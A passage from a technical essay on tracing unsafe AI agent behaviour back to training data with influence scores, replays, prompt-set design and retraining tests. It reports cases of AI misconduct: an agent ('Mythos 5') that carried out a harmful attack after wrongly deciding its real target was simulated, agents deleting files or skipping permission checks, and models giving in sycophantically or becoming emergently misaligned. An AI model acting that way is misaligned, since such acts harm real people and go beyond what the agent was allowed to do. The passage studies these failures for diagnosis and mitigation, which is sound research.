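Edited replays can also be used to define targets. Let $J_0$ be the attack rate with the original summary and $J_1$ the rate with a warning that the attack's target is a real person. Their average measures the agent's general tendency to attack, and the difference $J_0 - J_1$ measures how much the warning restrains it. Either can serve as the target.

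For Mythos 5 this difference was close to zero, but its gradient may not be. Training examples with positive scores would make the agent heed the warning more, and those with negative scores less. A developer who wants to know why the warning failed should look at the negative scores. Tracing the average rate can miss these examples, because they may have little effect on how often the agent attacks when there is no warning.

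This approach works best when the edit changes only one thing. Adding a warning also makes the summary longer and may suggest that the scenario is a test. A summary with an irrelevant sentence of similar length added is a better comparison than the unedited summary.

### Why questions about conduct make poor prompts

If the prompts are questions, the answers may reflect the model's judgement rather than its conduct, as with the yes-or-no score for deception. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 usually recognised that the attack would be harmful and still went ahead. Questions are easier to run, though, because each takes one short reply and needs no sandbox.

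According to The Indian Express, AISI attributes the gap to *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards continuing the task. While acting, the model justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, without considering the harm. It never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. AISI cautions that written reasoning alone cannot establish what caused the actions. If the explanation is right, though, the relevant training data taught the model to dismiss inconvenient evidence, and that data would not rank at the top for a question about harm.

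In Anthropic's study of the repository incident, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that an outside observer would not see its answers, so a target built from such answers would depend on how the question was asked. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model each tool response from the incident on its own. These copies were much more likely to judge that the response came from a real system than the model had been during the incident. A short prompt without the preceding history may therefore fail to reproduce the fault.

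Mixing questions with replays does not solve this. Suppose a set has 90 questions and 10 replays. A training example that promotes attacking might score 1.0 on each replay and 0 on each question, averaging 0.1. Another that only changes how the model answers questions about harm might score 0.2 on each question and 0 on each replay. It would average 0.18 and rank higher, despite having no effect on conduct. Questions work better as a separate target, because comparing the two rankings would then show whether the same data shaped both the model's judgement and its conduct.

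Questions are appropriate when the unsafe behaviour is itself an answer, such as dangerous medical advice.

### Did anyone trace the attack to training data?

The press accounts of the two October studies describe replays and analyses of the model's reasoning, but no search of the training data. AISI noted that finding out what drove the model's actions would require more experiments and more information about its training.

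In its earlier study of the other incidents, Anthropic searched its production models and their training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of the biased reasoning, and found no definitive root cause. Some reinforcement-learning transcripts contained biased reasoning, but its rate did not rise over training, which suggests that the training environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

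These findings cover rates and whole groups of environments, so they do not show whether particular episodes had an outsized effect. An influence score with a replay-based target could help investigate that. Even without an overall rise, a few episodes could have been influential, since their effect might appear only in unusual situations such as this one.

### Broad sets and real-world weights

Replays explain one kind of incident, so a developer who wants to know about unsafe behaviour in general needs a broad audit set. Such a set can easily leave out the situation that matters. For example, Anthropic's pre-release tests never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. A target averaged over those tests would have included no prompt that closely matched the conditions behind the repository incident.

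Even an average over a broad set of prompts may depend on a few of them. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, then tested them on ordinary user prompts. The original test for emergent misalignment had eight questions. For their own test, Li, Dai and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and kept the 822 to which a model told to be evil could give a clearly evil answer. This filter removes prompts that leave little room for misbehaviour.

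They used the model's internal activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the fine-tuning data. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers from the fine-tuned model. The Spearman correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the layer with the strongest relationship in each case. For the models before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

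An average behaviour rate can be more sensitive to some prompts than others, even when it weights them equally. For a single yes-or-no decision, the gradient of the rate on prompt $k$ contains the factor $J_k(1-J_k)$, where $J_k$ is that rate. The factor is 0.24 on a prompt where the agent misbehaves 40% of the time and about 0.02 where it misbehaves 2% of the time. If prompts close to the fine-tuning data and distant ones differ this much, the close ones could count about twelve times as heavily. If the aim is to explain why the behaviour spreads to unrelated tasks, the distant prompts need a separate target.

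Weighting prompts by how often they occur in real use is more practical, because it shows which training data accounts for the failures users encounter. Suppose the agent wrongly destroys files in 2% of clean-up tasks, which make up 30% of its work, and in 40% of server moves, which make up 0.5%. Failed clean-ups are then 0.6% of all tasks, and failed server moves are 0.2%. Clean-ups therefore matter more overall, although equal weights would make server moves dominate because the agent is twenty times as likely to fail on them.

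Matching the prompts to real use works poorly for rare disasters. Anthropic found three of its incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations that might have had internet access, so a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly have missed them all. A developer can deliberately include such cases and weight them by the harm they would cause as well as by their frequency. Choosing these weights is partly a value judgement, and the choice can change the ranking, as the share of forced-check prompts did in the deletion example.

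### *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on averaging over a prompt set, though it studies chat models rather than agents. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education, with a separate dataset for each subject, and asked which examples caused emergent misalignment.

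Their query set had 44 questions in three groups. Some asked the model about itself or its views, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Others asked for everyday personal advice, and the rest concerned safety, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the fine-tuned model, and another model scored each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned.

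They then used every answer in the target, weighting its gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. If $s_{qi}$ is the score of answer $y_{qi}$ to question $x_q$ and $\bar s_q$ is the average score for that question, the combined gradient is, in outline,

$$g \propto \sum_{q}\sum_{i} (\bar s_q - s_{qi})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{qi} \mid x_q).$$

Like a contrast target, subtracting each question's average tends to cancel out features that misaligned and aligned answers share, such as being written in English. It also stops questions with low overall scores from dominating.

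The questions still do not count equally. If all ten answers to a question score 0, every weight is zero and the question drops out. If half score 0 and half score 9, the weights are 4.5 and −4.5. If half score 2 and half score 3, the weights are only 0.5 and −0.5. The target therefore emphasises questions where the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly, and leaves out any where it always behaves equally badly.

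Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples with EK-FAC and with a simpler method, cosine similarity between gradients, and got similar results. They then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, twelve times for each condition.

| Career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
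| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful 20%, according to the classifier | about 47% |

Removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment only modestly, because the remaining bad advice was still enough to misalign the model. The ranking mattered more when the researchers trained on small selections. One selection of 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced only 20%. When they divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with predicted influence across the whole range.

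In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, the safety classifier told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But filtering with EK-FAC changed misalignment slightly more. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, such as one telling a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA. Selecting examples for these qualities did not work as well as using the influence scores.

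Using 22 or 36 of the 44 questions as the query set worked about as well as using all of them. Rankings based on one group of questions also predicted misalignment on the other two groups, though slightly less well than on their own. The comparison between groups is the better test of generalisation, because the evaluation of the 22-question ranking included those same 22 questions.

This is encouraging for small prompt sets, but it doesn't show that the rankings stayed the same. The study compared the query sets by retraining and did not report how many top-ranked examples they shared. Each training set also contained thousands of similar pieces of bad advice on one subject, so the behaviour was unlikely to have many separate causes. For an agent trained on code, web pages and office tasks, the results may depend more on the choice of prompts.

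The choice of model mattered more. Fine-tuning on the same data misaligned all the models tested, from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, but the most and least influential examples differed between them. On the car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had a Spearman correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Different training seeds of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Retraining confirmed the difference, since scores from another model usually worked less well than a model's own. An investigator who computes the target on a different model to save compute should expect to find some of the right examples and miss others.

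### Clustering prompts before averaging

When a prompt set may cover several causes, the investigator can group prompts whose gradients have a high cosine similarity, then average the gradients within each group and rank the training data once per group. In the file example, P and S would tie for first in the ranking for the clean-up prompts, while Q would come first and S last in the ranking for the move prompts. R would come third for the clean-up prompts and second for the move prompts, well behind the leaders in both.

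Indirect evidence suggests that one label can cover different mechanisms. Li and colleagues extracted a direction for misalignment from the activations of each fine-tuned model. For OLMo, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of about −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it *more* misaligned. These were separate models, so the result doesn't prove that misalignment in a single agent would have several causes, but it is a reason to check for different causes before averaging over everything a judge calls misaligned.

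Kim and colleagues' results suggest that prompts grouped by gradient may cluster by the format of the answer, so the investigator should check whether the groups simply separate tool calls from prose. Noise also makes related prompts look unrelated. The investigator can measure this noise by splitting the sampled episodes for one prompt into two halves and comparing their gradients. If the two halves have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, a similarity of 0.2 between two different prompts isn't evidence that their causes differ.

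### Keeping some prompts back

A ranking can fit the prompts used to build it without explaining the wider tendency. The investigator should therefore set some prompts aside before computing any scores and use them only to test the result. A random split makes this test too easy when many prompts are edits of the same incident, because nearly identical histories end up on both sides. Holding back whole incidents or kinds of task is better. Paulo and colleagues did something similar when they tested rankings from one group of questions on the others.

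Before retraining, the investigator can split the remaining prompts in half, rank the training data with each half, and count how many of the top hundred examples appear in both lists. If the lists share few examples, the prompts may be too few or too noisy, or the behaviour may have different causes in different prompts, which need separate targets. Adding more prompts of the same kind would help with noise but would not separate the causes.

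## Testing a target by retraining

A ranking can be stable across prompts and still point to the wrong training data. To check it, a developer can remove the top-ranked examples, retrain the agent and see whether it commits the unsafe act less often. This takes far more computing than producing the ranking, but it is the most direct way to choose between two targets that give different rankings.

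### The procedure

Only the target should differ between the rankings. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that existing attribution benchmarks contradict one another, and that nobody can tell why, because they differ in training text, queries and task all at once. With the attribution method and the training recipe fixed, the steps are:

1. Split the tasks into two parts and rank the training data under each candidate target, using only the first part.
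2. Remove the same number of top-ranked examples for each target. For comparison, remove several random sets of the same size, with similar lengths and sources.
3. Retrain from the same starting checkpoint, several times for each version of the data, with different random seeds.
4. Run every new agent on the second part of the tasks and count the episodes that contain the unsafe act.
5. Compare the behaviour rate for each target with the rate after random removal, and check that the agent can still do its work.

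Random removal is needed because removing any data shortens training and can weaken many behaviours at once. Matching the random sets by source also matters, because removing data from one source changes the mix. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text and arithmetic. Removing web text seemed to improve the models' arithmetic, but it also raised arithmetic's share of the training data from 50% to 57%.

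The test has to measure the behaviour, because each target would come out best if it were judged on its own measure. In the deletion example, removing the formatted text would lower the likelihood of the logged episode, as predicted, but leave the deletion rate at 10.8%. A behaviour-rate target has an advantage in this test because it estimates what the test measures. Held-out tasks and a different judge reduce that advantage.

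If the agent learned by reinforcement learning, even a good ranking may predict the result of retraining poorly, because retraining also changes the experience the agent goes on to collect.

### How many episodes and how many training runs

Let $p_1$ be the behaviour rate after random removal and $p_2$ the rate after targeted removal. The usual standard is a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real one 80% of the time. For each of the two versions of the data, this takes about

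$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes. Detecting a fall from 10.8% to 8% takes about 1,700 episodes per version, and detecting a halving to 5.4% takes about 400. For an act that occurs in 1% of episodes, even a halving takes about 4,700.

These figures assume that sampling episodes is the only source of noise, but two training runs on identical data also produce different agents. Suppose the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With one run per version and 1,700 episodes from each, a test that ignored this variation would find a significant difference nearly 40% of the time even when the change in data had no effect. A test that allowed for the variation would detect the fall to 8% only about 22% of the time. Running more episodes with the same two agents would barely help. Nine training runs per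 version, with about 380 episodes from each run, would restore the power to roughly 80%.

Averaging a measurement over training runs can also hide part of a training example's influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing one model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. An example can then influence the average of a measurement, its variance, or the shape of its whole distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the distribution most. The second removal made the predictions much less certain but shifted their average only modestly. The researchers also found images of handwritten digits that mainly affected the variance, and confirmed this by retraining.

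Removing some data might leave an agent's average deletion rate at 10% across retraining runs, but change the individual rates from all near 10% to half near 0% and half near 20%. A developer who releases one agent would care about this difference, so it is worth reporting the rate for every run as well as the average.

The rankings are noisy as well. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. One example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came late. This is another reason to repeat each ranking with new seeds before removing any data.

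### Why the standard accuracy score cannot choose a target

Researchers often judge attribution methods by the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues define as follows. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, and train a model $\theta_j$ on each. Predict the target for each model by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the true and predicted values:

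$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(\theta_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr).$$

A score of 1 means the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means its order is no better than chance. Park and colleagues say 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a good estimate.

The same target $f$ appears on both sides of the comparison, so a high LDS means that the method predicts its own target well, whatever that target is. The deletion example has four training examples, so there are six ways to train on two of them. If the effects are small enough to add up, the scores for the whole-episode likelihood rank the six resulting models perfectly by that likelihood, and the LDS is 1. But the same predictions have a correlation of −0.37 with the models' deletion rates.

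Replacing $f(\theta_j)$ with each retrained model's behaviour rate would turn the LDS into a test of targets. This test would take a lot of compute, because random subsets of a large dataset tend to produce models with very similar behaviour rates, and telling them apart would take many episodes for each of a hundred or more models. Retraining without the top-ranked data in each ranking should create larger differences with fewer models.

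### Removing data often changes very little

Rosser and Lee's online post, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes a broad test of removing training documents. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents and studied seven behaviours that were stronger afterwards, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with a probe, EK-FAC, changes in activations and a language-model judge, then retrained without the top 10% or 25%.

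Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not stop the model from validating feelings. Deleting every bold marker from the training data also did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

One training run largely failed, which made its ranking seem to work for another behaviour, references to ethical frameworks. The model's other behaviours also all matched those of the model before fine-tuning. A developer who measured only the unsafe act would have counted the run as a success.

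Each behaviour had 100 test questions. If a model shows a yes-or-no behaviour about half the time, 100 answers per model version are enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 20 percentage points or more. Rosser and Lee used graded scores, which can be more sensitive, but their results still don't rule out small effects.

They also checked their methods on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed half the mixture.

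| How they chose the 6,000 documents to remove | Risky documents left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |

The judge, the probe and the activation method all passed this check, so the scoring is a less likely explanation for their failures on ordinary behaviours. EK-FAC did not clearly pass, because with 800 answers per model its advantage over random removal was only about one standard error, even before allowing for differences between training runs. It also left fewer risky documents than the activation method did, but twice as much misalignment, so counting the planted examples a method finds cannot replace retraining.

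Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the seven behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any chat data would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of them, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. When the coding data also included the documents ranked highest for refusal, refusal came back. This reverse test is useful for agents too, because it shows whether the suspected data is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing the data shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

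### Rewriting the same examples

Deleting training examples may change a model too little to test a ranking of their influence. Luo and colleagues varied the intervention separately from the choice of examples. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, and took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. They deleted each set, doubled its weight, or kept the instructions and replaced the answers, then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They kept the data order fixed and applied the same interventions to matched random sets.

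Deleting or doubling examples had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying 800 or 3,200 examples produced no clear pattern. Replacing the answers with refusals worked much better, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

| Model | Original data | Random answers replaced | Highest-scoring replaced | Lowest-scoring replaced |
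|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The influence scores had therefore picked out examples that matter for this behaviour, even though deleting them did little. But rewriting gives the model new answers to learn from, so it can show that these examples are good places to intervene but not that the original answers caused the behaviour. That may be enough for a developer who wants a safer agent, but explaining an incident requires evidence of what caused it.

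A second experiment with OLMo2-7B shows why the random sets are needed. Luo and colleagues ranked the data by influence on refusing harmful requests and replaced answers with statements of compliance. On the HarmBench safety test, the model's score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 when they rewrote the highest-ranked examples, and to 0.631 when they rewrote random ones. Deleting the highest-ranked examples lowered it only to 0.825. On another set of harmful prompts, from WildJailbreak, rewriting the highest-ranked examples lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.346, so the ranking made almost no difference on that set.

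For an agent, the equivalent would be to keep a training task but rewrite the agent's actions, for example by inserting the permission check it skipped. This is harder than replacing a chat answer because the environment's later responses have to match the new actions.

### When the cause is spread over the whole dataset

Some behaviours are not caused by any small set of training examples. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 different objections. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training.

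Blank and colleagues ranked roughly 260,000 pairs with the probe method that had cut harmful compliance by 63% in OLMo 2. Removing as many as 60,000 of them had little effect on sycophancy. The data contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs involved conversations of more than one turn, and in the 11 pairs where a user corrected a fact, neither response gave in to a false objection.

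The cause was which models had written the responses. In about half the response pairs, the accepted response came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, and the large model caved 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that caved at a rate of 35%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' caving rates correlated at 0.83 with the caving rate of the model trained on their responses.

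Training on random subsets explains why filtering failed. About 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so discarding more than 70% of the dataset at random did not reduce sycophancy. If nearly all the other pairs carried the same weak signal, removing 60,000 could not do much, however they were ranked.

Scoring individual examples for sycophancy would not have revealed this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly training examples align with sycophancy directions in several models' activations. Preference data scored consistently higher than ordinary fine-tuning data only for OLMo 3.

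The closest retraining test on a language-model agent, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, also suggests a diffuse cause, since removing the harmful steps from the training episodes left the leak rate almost unchanged. The model that wrote the episodes mattered more. Training on harmless episodes written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a leak rate of 11.0%, compared with 15.5% for harmless episodes that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for the same tasks. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs on a single prompt, so the results may not hold for other situations. The study also didn't rank the data or include a random removal.

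### Why a removal failed

If removing the top-ranked examples works no better than removing random ones, the target may be wrong, the attribution method may have estimated it badly, or the cause may be spread over too much data. The developer can start to separate these explanations by computing the target on the retrained models.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The target fell as predicted, but the behaviour did not | Wrong target | Try another target with the same method |
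| The target fell no more than after random removal | Poor estimate or diffuse cause | Plant a known cause and see whether the method finds it |
| The method finds planted causes, and the behaviour survives random removal of most of the data | Diffuse cause | Remove or change whole sources |
| The behaviour appears after training on unrelated data | Earlier training stage | Test the starting checkpoint and search earlier data |

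The developer should train on random subsets of different sizes early, because this needs no ranking. If an agent trained on a random quarter of the data deletes files as often as one trained on all of it, removing 5% is unlikely to reduce the deletions, whichever target is used to choose that 5%. A common, easily recognised type of example, such as clean-up jobs, could still be causing them, so the developer should also try removing whole types of task.

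A planted cause has to resemble the suspected one, because a method that finds 6,000 pieces of openly risky advice may still miss thousands of harmless episodes that each slightly encourage deletion. Passing the check makes a poor estimate less likely but does not rule it out.

### What near-exact methods can settle

A more accurate attribution method would remove one of these explanations. Ilyas and Engstrom developed MAGIC, which computes the influence of each example by working backwards through every step of the training run. They fix the initial parameters and the data order, so only the data can change the result. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's predictions reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods did no better than chance on the language model.

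The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the method assumes that the effects of removing examples add up linearly. Removing 1% of the data keeps the scores accurate but may change the behaviour rate too little to detect. Removing 20% may cause a detectable change but makes the scores less reliable.

For each target, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as the training run. A behaviour rate averaged over thousands of episodes counts as one target. Comparing five targets would therefore take as much computing as 15 to 25 training runs, not counting the computing for the episodes.

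Long training runs are also a problem. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic over about 30,000 steps. The numbers grew so large that 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth gave finite scores, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. For windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99. The method might therefore work for an agent's fine-tuning stage, but its whole training history would be too long.

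In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found another source of error, which is that common methods of this kind assume plain gradient descent, although developers train nearly all modern models with an optimiser called AdamW. They left single examples out of single training steps and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between the two from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Errors also build up over the training steps that follow the example.

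In both of these papers, "trajectory" means the path that a model's parameters take during training, not an agent's episode, which other papers also call a trajectory. A "trajectory-based" method can have any target, including the probability of a single token.

Near-exact scores explain one particular model, and the ranking they produce may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation, at most 0.09, between rankings of the same text blocks across different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Paulo and colleagues, who fine-tuned existing models on bad advice, had found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds, so the problem may be worse when a model learns a skill from scratch. Broad types of data had more consistent effects. After random removal, Lee and colleagues' larger model solved 148 of 200 test problems, averaged over three seeds. Removing worked arithmetic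 examples instead cut that average to 0, while removing descriptions of arithmetic in words left it at about 144.

A developer who wants to explain why one agent deleted a file can repeat its training with the same seed and data order. Making the next agent safer requires finding an effect that persists across new seeds, and the developer may have to look for it in groups of examples.

### No direct comparison on agents yet

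No published study appears to have ranked a language-model agent's training data under several targets and then retrained on each resulting version of the data. Schoenegger and Roth compare attribution methods but keep the target fixed. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses a contrast target for agents, comparing the action the agent took with an alternative such as following the safety rules. However, like Chen and colleagues, it traces the action to earlier parts of the episode rather than to training data. Kowal and colleagues compared a probe target with a likelihood target by retraining, but on chat models rather than agents.

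The missing experiment is large but feasible for a small agent. It would compare six versions of the training data, one for each of the four targets, one with examples removed at random and one unchanged. Nine training runs per version and 380 episodes per run make 54 runs and about 20,000 episodes. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, this would be enough to detect a fall from 10.8% to 8% against random removal. Two good targets may differ by much less, and separating them would need a larger experiment.

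A first experiment could use less compute by planting the cause in the training data. A researcher could add a few hundred episodes in which the agent skips a permission check, see how highly each target ranks them, and retrain only for the most promising targets. The planted episodes should vary in wording and format, and some should teach the habit without containing a deletion. Otherwise the experiment would favour the target that is best at finding text that looks like the log.
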